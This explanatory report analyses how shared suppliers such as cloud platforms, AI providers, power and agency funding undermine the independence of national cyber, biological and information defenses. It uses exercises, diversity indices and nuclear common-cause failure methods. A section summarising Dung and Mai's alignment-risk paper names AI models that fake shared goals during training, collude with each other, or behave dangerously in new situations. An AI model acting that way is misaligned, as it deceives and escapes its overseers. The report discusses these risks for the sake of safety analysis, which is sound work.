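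In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, ran Event 201, an exercise that combined a simulated outbreak of a new coronavirus with a session on false information. When a real coronavirus appeared a few months later, people shared the exercise online as proof that someone had planned the pandemic, much as people took the alert test of November 2026 for the start of a blackout. Organizers of combined exercises should expect such misreadings and explain in advance what they are doing.

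Most exercises about AI have focused on cyber incidents. In June 2024 CISA gathered more than 50 experts from government and AI companies for the first federal tabletop exercise on a security incident involving an AI system, and it held a second for the financial sector that September. In 2025 the research institute RAND ran a series of exercises in which players advised the president during widespread cyberattacks that turned out to involve AI agents. The players spent much of their effort trying to work out who or what was responsible, because a rogue AI system requires a different response than a foreign government does.

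There seems to be no public record of an exercise in which the failure of one supplier weakened cyber, biological and information defenses together. Governments may have held one in secret.

### What a combined exercise needs

Three scenarios run on the same day can still miss the delay that occurs when all three defenses need the same support desk at once. Suppose that Login P from the example above fails and that its support desk can restore access for 40 people an hour by hand. If each of the three defenses that use it has 60 staff and rehearses the failure on a different day, each has everyone back at work in an hour and a half. If all three need the desk on the same morning, restoring access for all 180 people takes four and a half hours.

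A combined exercise reveals this delay only if the support desk takes part. Organizers often play the absent companies and answer every call immediately, so no queue forms. Pendleton and colleagues recommend that cloud providers bring outside participants into more demanding exercises, partly as a stress test. Providers would also have to reveal whose service they would restore first, because customers seldom know this.

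An exercise should actually cut off the support that people rely on, at least for the participants. If they only say they would switch to paper or to a second AI model, nobody finds out that the forms are out of print or that the second model lacks the case history. Turning off a live defense is risky, so organizers can start with a copy of the system or at a quiet hour. For years, Netflix has used a program that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with whatever breaks.

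An exercise should make anyone named in both the cyber plan and the outbreak plan choose between them. It should also run longer than the backup supplies last, which for mobile masts can mean more than eight hours.

Finally, organizers need a basis for comparison. They could run each scenario alone, then all of them together with the shared service working, then all of them together without it. If teams complete 90% of their urgent tasks in the first case, 75% in the second and 45% in the third, competition for people explains a loss of about 15 points and the outage about 30. Organizers run most exercises only once, so they can list problems but can't tell which of them came from the overlap.

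### Whether anyone acts on the lessons

Exercises before COVID-19 found weaknesses that governments had not fixed when the pandemic began. The October 2019 draft report on the Crimson Contagion exercise described confusion over whether the health department or the disaster agency, FEMA, was in charge. In March 2020, during the real response, the White House moved the lead from the health department to FEMA. In Britain, a 2016 influenza exercise called Cygnus produced 22 recommendations. Evidence to the official inquiry showed that the government had completed only eight of them by the first months of the pandemic. Some of the people who should have carried out the rest had moved to Brexit work.

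GridEx V is a similar case with weaker evidence. Its advice about gas companies came out in 2020, less than a year before the Texas power cuts showed how much the gas and electricity industries depend on each other. But the exercise was about attacks, not cold weather, and utilities had little time to act on the advice.

South Korea did better with an exercise on 17 December 2019, in which about two dozen of its disease specialists worked through a scenario where a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They devised a method for testing for a new coronavirus, and health officials used it when the first real case arrived in January 2020. The timing was lucky. It also helped that the people who found the problem had the authority to fix it and didn't need money from anyone else's budget. CISA's AI tabletop exercises also led to a modest result, a guide published in January 2025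 on how companies and the government should share information about AI incidents.

Lessons about shared dependencies will usually be harder to act on than these, because no single agency owns the problem. The health agency can't change the login service that a cyber agency's contractor uses, and both agencies may lack money for the change. Deadlines could help. The British inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and a plan of action within six. Governments could also repeat an old scenario and count how many earlier problems recur. That would be better evidence of whether anyone had acted on them than a list of completed recommendations. In the United States, CISA's October 2026 strategy includes a plan to modernize its exercises, and the agency is due to report on its progress within a year.

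## How is the diversity of a defense portfolio measured?

A dependency map shows which defenses share a supplier, but it does not give a single figure that officials could track from year to year or compare between countries. Ecologists, economists and energy planners calculate such figures with formulas that work for suppliers as well as for species or fuels. No government seems to have published a figure for its whole defense portfolio, so the supplier examples below use invented numbers.

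### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared definitions of diversity from many fields and found the same three properties in all of them. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the whole is divided among them, and disparity is how different they are from each other. Diversity increases when any one of these properties increases and the other two stay the same.

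His examples come from electricity. A system with equal shares of four fossil fuels is less diverse than one with equal shares of coal, nuclear and renewable energy, even though it has more sources. Disparity alone is not enough either. A country that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may have a less diverse supply than a country that relies equally on three similar ones.

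The number of kinds depends on how the analyst defines a kind. Renewable energy can count as one kind or as several, such as wind, solar and hydro. Likewise, two companies that resell the same AI model could count as two suppliers or one.

### The Simpson and Rao measures

Suppose that three AI suppliers serve a country's defense programs. Supplier A has 50% of the programs, B has 30% and C has 20%. The Simpson index adds up the squares of these shares:

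0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

This is the chance that two programs picked at random use the same supplier (the same program can come up twice). US regulators use the same sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge how concentrated a market is. Its inverse, 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, is the effective number of suppliers. Three suppliers with these unequal shares are as diverse as 2.6 suppliers with equal shares.

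The Simpson index treats any two suppliers as completely different. In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed a measure, now called Rao's quadratic entropy, that includes disparity. Write pᵢ for the share of supplier i, and dᵢⱼ for the disparity between suppliers i and j, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

Q = sum of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ over all i and j

Q is the average disparity between two programs picked at random. Each pair of suppliers counts twice, because either can be picked first. If the disparity between any two different suppliers is 1, Q equals 1 minus the Simpson index, or 0.62 here. The effective number becomes 1 ÷ (1 − Q). *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a family of measures that includes this one and applies to any collection of things divided into types.

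Now suppose that A and B share a cloud platform, and that an analyst therefore sets the disparity between them at 0.2 instead of 1:

Q = 2 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.38
Effective number = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6

The shared platform reduces the portfolio's effective number of suppliers by one. If B and C shared it instead, the effective number would be 2.1, because fewer programs would depend on the platform.

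The measure can also help decide how to divide programs among suppliers. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. Equal numbers of each species would make the pond two-thirds frog, so the most diverse pond is more than one-third newt. When A and B share a platform, diversity is highest with about 47% of the programs at C and about 26% each at A and B, which gives an effective number of 2.1.

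### Stirling's general formula

Stirling's formula uses the same ingredients as Rao's but adds two exponents, here called a and b:

Δ = sum of (dᵢⱼ)ᵃ × (pᵢ × pⱼ)ᵇ over all pairs of suppliers

He counts each pair once, so when both exponents are 1 his result is half of Rao's Q. Setting an exponent to 0 removes the factor it applies to from the formula.

| a | b | Property | No shared platform | A and B share a platform |
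|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety (the number of pairs) | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Variety and balance | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | Variety and disparity | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | All three | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A report that covered only the number of suppliers and their market shares (the top two rows) would miss the shared platform.

Exponents between 0 and 1 give each property a partial weight. Stirling doubted that a single definitive index is possible, and meant the formula as a way to test how far a conclusion depends on the analyst's assumptions, including the choice of exponents.

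### What counts as a difference?

The disparity of 0.2 was a judgment about hosting. Suppliers can also differ in ownership, code, training data and jurisdiction. Suppose that A, B and C are separate companies, that C built its product partly on code that A had published, that A and B are in the same country, and that all three trained their models on much of the same public text. An analyst might score them like this:

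| Feature | A and B | A and C | B and C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Code | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Hosting | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Jurisdiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Averaging the five scores for each pair gives an effective number of 1.7, while using each pair's lowest score gives 1.1. Depending on the scoring, the effective number for the same three suppliers ranges from 1.1 to 2.6. Officials could make the portfolio look diverse by scoring only ownership, and Stirling warns that appeals to diversity are sometimes little more than rhetoric.

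Reporting the rows separately is probably better than averaging them, because each concerns a different kind of failure. Ownership matters if a company goes bankrupt, hosting if a data center loses power, and jurisdiction if a government orders models withdrawn. Training data matters because models trained on the same data may share blind spots.

Analysts can measure similarity in blind spots, instead of judging it, by using the correlation ρ between two models' errors. If N models have equal shares and every pair has the same correlation, 1 ÷ (1 − Q) becomes N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ], the formula used earlier to calculate how many independent models a panel is equivalent to. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between small models from four developers. At that correlation, A, B and C would be equivalent to about 1.6 suppliers, even if they shared no cloud platform.

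Company names are a poor substitute for this measurement. Ghanem calls them weak evidence of independence, partly because vendors test their models against the same benchmarks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, and two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. Limiting the influence of extreme questions lowered this to between 0.64 and 0.67. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families. These correlations are between averages over many answers, so errors on single answers would be less correlated. Company names are still somewhat informative, since Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same company.

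Visible differences can also be misleading. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports that programs with different structures often failed on the same inputs, and that no group of models beat the best single one. Tieman and Markou found that models with less similar text share fewer errors, but only after correcting for how often each character appears. Without that correction, such models shared slightly more errors.

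Tieman and Markou conclude that diversity should be defined by the failure it is meant to prevent. They borrow the idea of response diversity from ecology, where it means that species with the same role react differently to a disturbance. If one grass survives drought and another survives flooding, a meadow can keep feeding cattle through either.

### Uses and critics

Energy planners have long paid attention to diversity, because losing one fuel can threaten a whole country. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025) publishes an index of how diversified total energy supply was from 1973 to 2023. Stirling illustrated his method on British electricity, comparing 29 ways of generating power on 20 features, such as whether they burn fossil fuel or need specialist infrastructure, weighted from 6 to 48. He called the result one hypothetical perspective, and other weights would favor other mixes.

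He also combined diversity with performance:

Value of the mix = performance of its parts + δ × diversity

When δ is zero, only performance counts. As δ rises, the best mix includes more options that perform worse on their own. Nobody can calculate the right δ from the formula, because δ expresses how much performance a society is willing to give up for protection against surprises.

Critics question whether fuel diversity offers real protection. Devin Hartman, a former analyst at the US energy regulator, argues in R Street's *Is fuel diversity a false god* that there is little evidence linking diverse fuel supplies to better-performing electricity markets. He would rather give companies incentives to manage risk and reliability directly. Covatariu and Bazilian (2026), in *Variety is Not Enough*, dispute Winston Churchill's claim that safety in oil lies in "variety and variety alone". For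 example, a country that buys oil, gas and coal from one exporter faces the same political risk for all three fuels.

Research-policy analysts use the same measure to estimate how interdisciplinary a journal or a team is. *The mosaic of science* uses the three properties to describe research groups in Colombia. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, object that the measure gives odd results, such as placing Rotterdam and Jerusalem above Shanghai and Paris in a ranking of 20 cities by the diversity of their patents. They blame the Simpson part of the formula, which mixes variety and balance, and propose measuring the three properties separately and multiplying the results. Their version puts Shanghai first and Rotterdam 16th, which is closer to what most people would expect but does not prove that the new measure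 is right.

The new version suits defenses less well than Rao's measure because it averages disparity without weighting by supplier size. A platform shared by A and B therefore lowers the score exactly as much as one shared by B and C, whereas Rao's measure gives more weight to the platform that carries more programs.

Leydesdorff and colleagues also describe a counterexample by Ronald Rousseau, which shows that Rao's measure does not always rise when shares become more even. The same happens with the three suppliers when A and B are on one platform: equal thirds give an effective number of 1.96, less than the 2.1 from giving C almost half. This breaks one of Stirling's own criteria, but a defender should want the measure to favor a larger share for C, because A and B share a platform.

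Variety can also grow while disparity shrinks. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) studied US industries from 1850 to 2010. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 to about 80 by 1960, as employment spread more evenly among them. But the industries increasingly employed people in the same occupations. Adjusted for this overlap, the number fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000. The same could happen to a defense portfolio if agencies kept adding suppliers that all built on the same few models.

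In computer security, *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) applied ecologists' diversity indices to software and found less diversity than in any natural ecosystem, or even on very large farms. It ignored similarities between programs, but suggested measuring them by shared lines of code. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that diversity can raise security, lower it or make no difference, depending on conditions. It can lower security when an attacker needs only one of many different checks to fail, as with the DNA companies.

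### One shared feature is enough

A diversity index can be high even when one shared component could stop every defense, because the index averages many differences. If defenses A, B and C differ in 19 of 20 features, the disparity between each pair is 0.95 and the effective number is 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.6 for these shares. If the twentieth feature is a login service that all three share, one fault there still stops them all.

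Comparing suppliers in pairs also fails to distinguish a service that all of them share from services shared only by pairs, a problem van Dam illustrates with words that share letters. Suppose that three suppliers of defenses have equal shares and that each needs three services. In one portfolio, all three use the same login service and have nothing else in common. In the other, A and B share a login service, B and C share a cloud platform, and A and C share a software library. In both portfolios, any two suppliers use five services between them and share one, so every disparity is 0.8 and Rao's measure gives an effective number of 2.1.

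In the first portfolio, a fault in the common login service stops all three suppliers, while no single fault in the second stops more than two. If each service is down 1% of the time, independently of the rest, all three suppliers are down together about 1% of the time in the first portfolio and 0.06% in the second. Van Dam's measure covers the whole set instead of pairs, but it rates the first portfolio as more diverse, at 2.08 against 1.89, because it uses seven different services and the second uses six. That ranking makes sense for comparing the range of skills in an economy, but a defender who needs at least one supplier working should prefer the second portfolio.

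A defender who needs two suppliers working would instead choose the common login, because at least two suppliers are down about 1.1% of the time with it and 3% of the time with the three separate links. No index can rank the two portfolios unless it accounts for how many suppliers the defense needs.

Comparing suppliers misses shared features that do not belong to any supplier. Ghanem points out that when several models check software, they all judge it against a specification that none of them wrote. A mistake in that specification gets past every model, however different they are.

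A simpler measure from Leinster and Meckes's family avoids some of these problems. It considers only the most exposed type. For a single service, such as hosting, an analyst can treat suppliers that use the same provider as identical and the rest as completely different. The measure is then 1 divided by the largest share of programs that one fault can stop. The platform behind A and B carries 80% of the programs, so the result is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Repeating this for login services, data sources and other supports would show which one leaves the portfolio most exposed, without anyone having to decide how different two companies are.

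## Can the nuclear method be applied to a whole portfolio of defenses?

Diversity measures describe how alike a country's suppliers are, but officials also need to know how often several defenses will be unavailable at the same time. Nuclear engineers estimate this for pumps and generators. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a real set of cyber, biological and information defenses, so the portfolio below is invented.

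### An invented portfolio

Suppose a country has one defense of each kind, and each is down 4% of the time because of its own faults. Three shared causes, independent of each other, add to this downtime.

| Shared cause | Share of the time | Defenses it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power or telecommunications | 0.2% | All three |
| Loss of an AI provider | 0.5% | Cyber and information |
| Agency shutdown | 1% | Biological and information |

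The numbers are invented but not unreasonable. For example, if a 43-day government shutdown like the one in 2025 happened once every 12 years, the government would be shut down about 1% of the time.

A loss of power or telecommunications stops everything by itself, with probability 0.002. During the other 99.8% of the time, all three defenses can still be down in four ways:

- The AI provider and the agency are both out: 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000050
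- Only the AI provider is out, and the biological defense has its own fault: 0.005 × 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.000198
- Only the agency is out, and the cyber defense has its own fault: 0.01 × 0.995 × 0.04 = 0.000398
- Neither is out, and all three defenses have their own faults: 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.04³ = 0.000063

These add up to 0.000709, so

P(all three down) = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.000709 ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27%

That is about 24 hours a year. To see what an official would expect after studying the defenses one at a time, calculate how often each is down for any reason:

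Cyber: 1 − 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.96 = 4.67%
Biological: 1 − 0.998 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 5.15%
Information: 1 − 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 5.62%

The product of these is 0.0135%, or a little over an hour a year. The true figure is 20 times as high.

The average defense is down 5.15% of the time. Putting that value and the joint probability of 0.27% into the beta-factor formula for three components gives a beta factor of about 0.05. This looks reassuringly low, but it hides a lot. About 30% of the information defense's downtime comes from shared causes, since it depends on all three supports. As with the three pumps earlier, the beta-factor model also underestimates the chance that at least two are down. With β = 0.05 it gives about 0.95%, and the correct figure is

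0.002 + 0.998 × (0.01495 + 0.98505 × 0.00467) ≈ 0.0215, or 2.15%

Here 0.01495 is the chance that the AI provider or the agency is out, and 0.00467 is the chance that at least two defenses have their own faults.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, faced a similar problem with software in nuclear control systems. They used a version of the model, developed by Kančev and Čepin in 2012, that lets one component belong to several groups and gives each group its own beta factor. The information defense would then have beta factors of 0.036 for power and telecommunications, 0.089 for the AI provider and 0.178 for the agency. But this version assumes that the components in a group are equally reliable. The cyber defense is down less often, so the same power failures would give it a beta factor of 0.043 rather than 0.036. Listing each shared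 cause with its own probability avoids this conflict.

### Which remedy helps most?

| Remedy | All three down | At least two down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 2.15% |
| Use a different AI provider for the information defense | 0.25% | 1.73% |
| Halve every defense's own faults | 0.24% | 1.81% |
| Cut the agency-shutdown risk from 1% to 0.25% | 0.24% | 1.41% |
| Cut the power and telecommunications risk from 0.2% to 0.05% | 0.12% | 2.00% |

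Protecting power and telecommunications is by far the best way to avoid losing all three defenses at once, because power and telecommunications failures account for about three quarters of the 0.27%. Using a different AI provider barely helps, since one power failure still stops all three.

If losing any two defenses would already be a disaster, the ranking of remedies changes completely. Protecting power becomes the least useful and preventing shutdowns the most useful. Officials therefore have to decide which outcome they want to prevent before they rank the remedies. They should also consider what each remedy does on ordinary days. Halving every defense's own faults does little to prevent total failure, but it cuts each defense's downtime by more than a third.

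### The defenses are unlike each other

Beta and alpha factors describe groups of nearly identical machines, which is the most obvious objection to applying them to a whole portfolio of defenses. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that its parameters come from redundant components within one system, and that the models assume every component in a group is equally reliable. If a backup generator differs enough to need its own failure data, analysts normally leave it out of the group, and an outbreak database and a fake-video detector differ far more than two generators do. The agency's models also omit common-cause failures between different systems, which the agency acknowledges makes them too optimistic.

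Even for similar machines, parameters estimated within one reactor are a poor guide to joint failures across reactors at the same site. NRC staff found 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, and only 10 affected both reactors at a site. As a temporary measure, the agency tells analysts to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 when they estimate joint failures across reactors, and to test how much other values change the result. The count of 10 is probably too low, because the staff looked for joint failures that occurred at both reactors at about the same time and would have missed a cause that disabled only one machine at each.

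The best reply is to include the shared supports directly in the calculation, as the invented portfolio does. A power failure stops a hospital laboratory and a server room even if they have nothing else in common. The ten cases support this, since six involved strainers, which debris in the cooling water can clog at both reactors. In one case, in April 2003, extreme environmental conditions disabled strainers and diesel generators at two reactors on the same day. The agency leaves that event out of its parameters, although this kind of failure matters most for a portfolio of dissimilar defenses.

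Engineers in other industries already analyze dependence between unlike systems. A chemical plant may have an ordinary control system, an alarm and an automatic shutdown system, each meant to catch what the others miss. ISA 84, a US standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, requires designers to check, either qualitatively or quantitatively, that common-cause failures between these layers are rare enough. Norwegian rules for the oil industry similarly require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* examines a reactor whose control and safety systems share instruments. It starts with a method that treats the layers separately, then identifies the shared parts and builds a fault tree that includes them, along with beta factors for other common causes.

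A beta factor must still cover unlisted causes, and its value is uncertain even within one industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. Engineers there had been relying on expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry, and the standard handbook put beta between 5% and 7% for the equipment in the study. From the reports, Hauge and colleagues estimated values of 11% to 20%, two to four times as high. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment, while others had many.

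The next table shows the effect of assuming that a fraction β of the faults counted as each defense's own comes from unlisted causes that stop all three. A β of 0.01 is the usual starting value, 0.1, multiplied by the NRC's factor of 0.1, and a β of 0.15 is typical of the oil and gas equipment.

| Leftover β | No remedy | Different AI provider | Halve own faults | Protect power and telecommunications |
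|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| 0.15 | 0.86% | 0.84% | 0.53% | 0.71% |

Protecting power remains the best remedy until the leftover β reaches about 0.06. Above that, halving the defenses' own faults helps more, if doing so also halves the unlisted shared faults, as the beta-factor model assumes. A value of 0.15 is probably too high for defenses as different as these, because the valves and detectors in the oil study shared designs and maintenance crews. But nobody has measured the right value, and the choice of remedy can depend on it.

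### There are few tests and few records

Plant operators test their pumps on a schedule and have reported failures for decades. A pandemic plan may go years without a realistic test, so even the 4% in the example would be hard to establish. If a hidden fault develops once in ten years on average and an annual test reveals it, the defense is down for about six months in every ten years, or 5% of the time. With monthly tests, it would be down about 0.4% of the time. Officials who do not know how often a defense gets a realistic test could easily misjudge its unavailability by a factor of ten.

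Shorthill and colleagues explain how engineers use an eight-item checklist to estimate beta when they have no failure records. Analysts grade a system from A (poor) to E (ideal) on each item. Each grade is worth a certain number of points, and beta is the total divided by 51,000. Straight As give a beta of 0.3, straight Bs about 0.07, straight Cs about 0.017 and straight Es 0.001. Two analysts who differ by one grade on every item will therefore get betas that differ by a factor of about four. The 19-item checklist has a different weakness. It multiplies scores between 0 and 1, so one good score can make beta low even when the others are poor. If 18 defenses against common causes score 0.99, which is nearly useless, and one scores 0.1, beta is only 0.083.

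Software makes the scale harder to set. Redundant copies of one program share every defect in it, so Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit for software from 0.3 to 0.999. They note that a defect causes a failure only under particular conditions, so variations in inputs or maintenance can still keep copies from failing together. The same could be true of two defenses that use one AI model for different tasks. The invented portfolio includes the loss of the AI provider but not a blind spot in the provider's model, which would need a separate entry with a much less certain probability.

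Records are better for the supports than for the defenses. Grid operators log blackouts, AI companies publish their outages, and budget histories show how often agencies have closed. Where records are missing, analysts can use ranges. Suppose every input in the example could be off by a factor of three in either direction. All three defenses would be down at once 0.07% of the time if every true value is at the low end, and 1.3% of the time if every one is at the high end. Although these estimates differ by a factor of about 18, protecting power is the best remedy at both ends, but only narrowly at the high end.

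Cutting the power risk by three quarters is not always the better option. If power failures are a third as common as assumed and the defenses' own faults are three times as common, all three defenses are down at once 0.42% of the time. Halving the defenses' own faults then lowers this to 0.18%, while cutting the power risk lowers it only to 0.37%. Both frequencies are therefore worth measuring carefully. Tests can measure how often the defenses fail on their own, and they also shorten those faults.

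### Attackers choose their targets

Past failure rates are a poor guide to what an attacker will choose to disable, but officials can ask, without using them, what protection would remain if each thing the defenses depend on were lost.

In the invented portfolio, losing power or telecommunications leaves no defense working. Losing the AI provider leaves only the biological defense, which is down 5.2% of the time, and an agency shutdown leaves only the cyber defense, which is down 4.7% of the time. By this test, the two losses are about equally dangerous. In the original calculation, the agency contributed twice as much to total failure because shutdowns were twice as common. An attack on the AI provider during a shutdown would also stop every defense, so the test should cover pairs of supports too. The test requires no estimate of how likely an attack is, but it does not show how much to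 spend on preventing one.

### Shared failure conditions without probabilities

When there are no usable numbers, analysts can still list the conditions under which each defense might fail and look for overlaps. Dung and Mai (2025) did this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They calculate that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

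Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques against seven conditions:

- safety costs more than developers are willing to pay
- AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
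- a model trained to behave well acts dangerously in new situations

Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods. In the first, people rate a model's answers; in the second, an AI system rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The second and third share six of the seven weaknesses. The first has five of those six, and lacks only the risk of collusion between AI systems, because people give the ratings. Using all three together therefore adds much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would.

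Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other well. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is hiding its goals. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one condition, dangerous behavior in new situations, threatens both techniques. They also note that nobody has yet shown whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined.

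Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and an inconsistency in it shows how easily such scores can go wrong. Their table marks iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among the strongest on their list.

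A government could make the same kind of table for its defenses before it had any failure data. For the invented portfolio, the table would correctly show that the information defense is exposed to all three shared causes and that only the loss of power or telecommunications stops everything. But the AI provider and the agency would look equally important, because each stops two defenses and the table doesn't record how often each does so. Two defenses that share a condition may survive it, since Dung and Mai count any condition in which a technique has more than a negligible chance of failing.

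### Rankings are more reliable than forecasts

The method is useful for ranking shared supports and remedies once officials have chosen the outcome they want to avoid. They can trust a ranking if it stays the same across the plausible values of every input, including the leftover β. If the ranking changes, as it does here when the leftover β rises above about 0.06, the analyst at least learns which input needs to be measured. The analysis requires only a spreadsheet and a dependency map.

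The 0.27% itself is much less trustworthy, and would be even if it came from real data instead of invented numbers. One overlooked cause that stops all three defenses 0.1% of the time would raise it to 0.37%, adding more than the AI provider and the agency contribute together. Correcting such an error from experience would take a very long time. If total failures lasted about ten days each, 0.27% would mean an average of one per decade, and 37% of decades would have none. If the true risk were three times as high, about 5% of decades would still have none. Ten years without a total failure would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

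## Is it better to diversify suppliers or to strengthen the one that everyone shares?

In the invented portfolio, protecting the shared power supply did far more to prevent total failure than giving one defense a different AI provider, but different assumed numbers could have reversed that result. Security experts have debated the same choice for real suppliers since 2003.

### The argument against monoculture

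Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* in September 2003, when more than 90% of personal computers ran Windows. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy all of it. They argued that all large programs have flaws, so attackers will keep finding them in Windows, and each flaw exposes nearly every computer at once. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the interfaces between its programs, so that competitors could replace individual parts. They also suggested that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

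The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar argument about cloud companies. After the CrowdStrike failure, EFF (2024) blamed the concentration of power in a few companies and called for interoperability, which would let customers switch between cloud services or combine them. During the November 2026 outages, Mir (2026) added in *Outage Chaos* that governments should use antitrust law to end reliance on "a few cloud monopolists". *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists other legal options, including structural separation, which keeps a cloud platform's owner out of businesses that depend on the platform.

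CrowdStrike doesn't fit this argument well. It had several large competitors, and the damage was severe because of who its customers were, which antitrust law would not have changed.

The libertarian Cato Institute also wants alternatives, but expects competition to provide them. Its *When Systems Go Down, Competition Matters* points out that the messaging service Signal kept working when Outlook failed, while the FAA's monopoly on air traffic control left airlines with no alternative. But Signal became unreachable when Amazon's servers failed in October 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech*. Signal could back up Outlook because it did not depend on Microsoft, but it would be a poor backup for a tool that runs on Amazon. Air traffic control is a poor candidate for competition because two rival controllers cannot direct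 the same aircraft. Its backups have to be inside one system.

### The argument for large suppliers

The computer scientist Timothy Wood says in the Washington Examiner's *How do cloud service outages happen?* that large providers can offer cheaper and fundamentally better services because of their size. They can afford security staff around the clock, and when they fix their own servers, every customer gets the fix. An auditor can also inspect one large provider more easily than thousands of separate server rooms.

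In March 2021 attackers exploited four flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email software, on servers that organizations ran themselves. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, but ten days later about 82,000 of roughly 400,000 servers still lacked it. By one estimate, the attackers broke into at least 30,000 organizations in the United States. The case shows how slowly many customers patch, but it does not show that Microsoft patches faster, because its hosted version did not have the flaws.

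The hosted version was breached two years later, when intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. There were far fewer victims than in 2021, but the key could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. Insurers told Pendleton and colleagues that with the cloud, small losses become rarer while the largest possible loss grows, and these two cases fit that pattern.

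Strengthening a shared supplier could also mean giving it more government attention. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) argues for treating AI infrastructure as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water. It bases its argument on CISA's criteria, which include whether a disruption would be debilitating and whether existing rules manage the risks of the whole sector. A designation would mainly bring companies and officials together to plan and share information, and would not by itself require an AI provider to add backup capacity.

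A second supplier also brings its own faults. If two suppliers each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, storing an agency's files with both protects the agency against an outage at one of them but raises the chance that the files are stolen from 2% to almost 4%.

### Measured benefits of diversity

The best measurements concern particular tools. In 2008 Jon Oberheide and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 7,220 pieces of malware against a system that ran ten antivirus engines in parallel. Its coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's. Miguel Garcia and colleagues later examined 18 years of National Vulnerability Database entries for 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few flaws in common. Their study counted flaws rather than attacks, and the database may not record every system that has a given flaw.

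But an organization that uses an uncommon product can still be attacked. In March 2004, a worm called Witty attacked firewall programs made by the security company Internet Security Systems. Only about 12,000 vulnerable computers were online, but the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes and began damaging their disks. Diversity across the internet limited the total damage but did not protect the organizations that used those programs.

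Nobody seems to have compared similar countries or industries that differ mainly in how many suppliers they use, so neither side has shown that its policy works better overall.

### When nuclear regulators require a different design

The NRC has faced this choice for decades and does not require a different design everywhere. In one early case, at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, a reactor failed to shut down automatically because both of its shutdown breakers stuck, and operators had to shut it down by hand. The breakers were the same type and had both been poorly maintained. In 1984 the NRC required plants like Salem to add equipment of a different design that starts backup cooling and stops the turbine even if the normal shutdown system fails.

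Digital controls raised the problem again, because redundant channels often run the same software. In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy with four parts:

1. The designer looks for ways in which a common-cause failure could disable the digital safety system.
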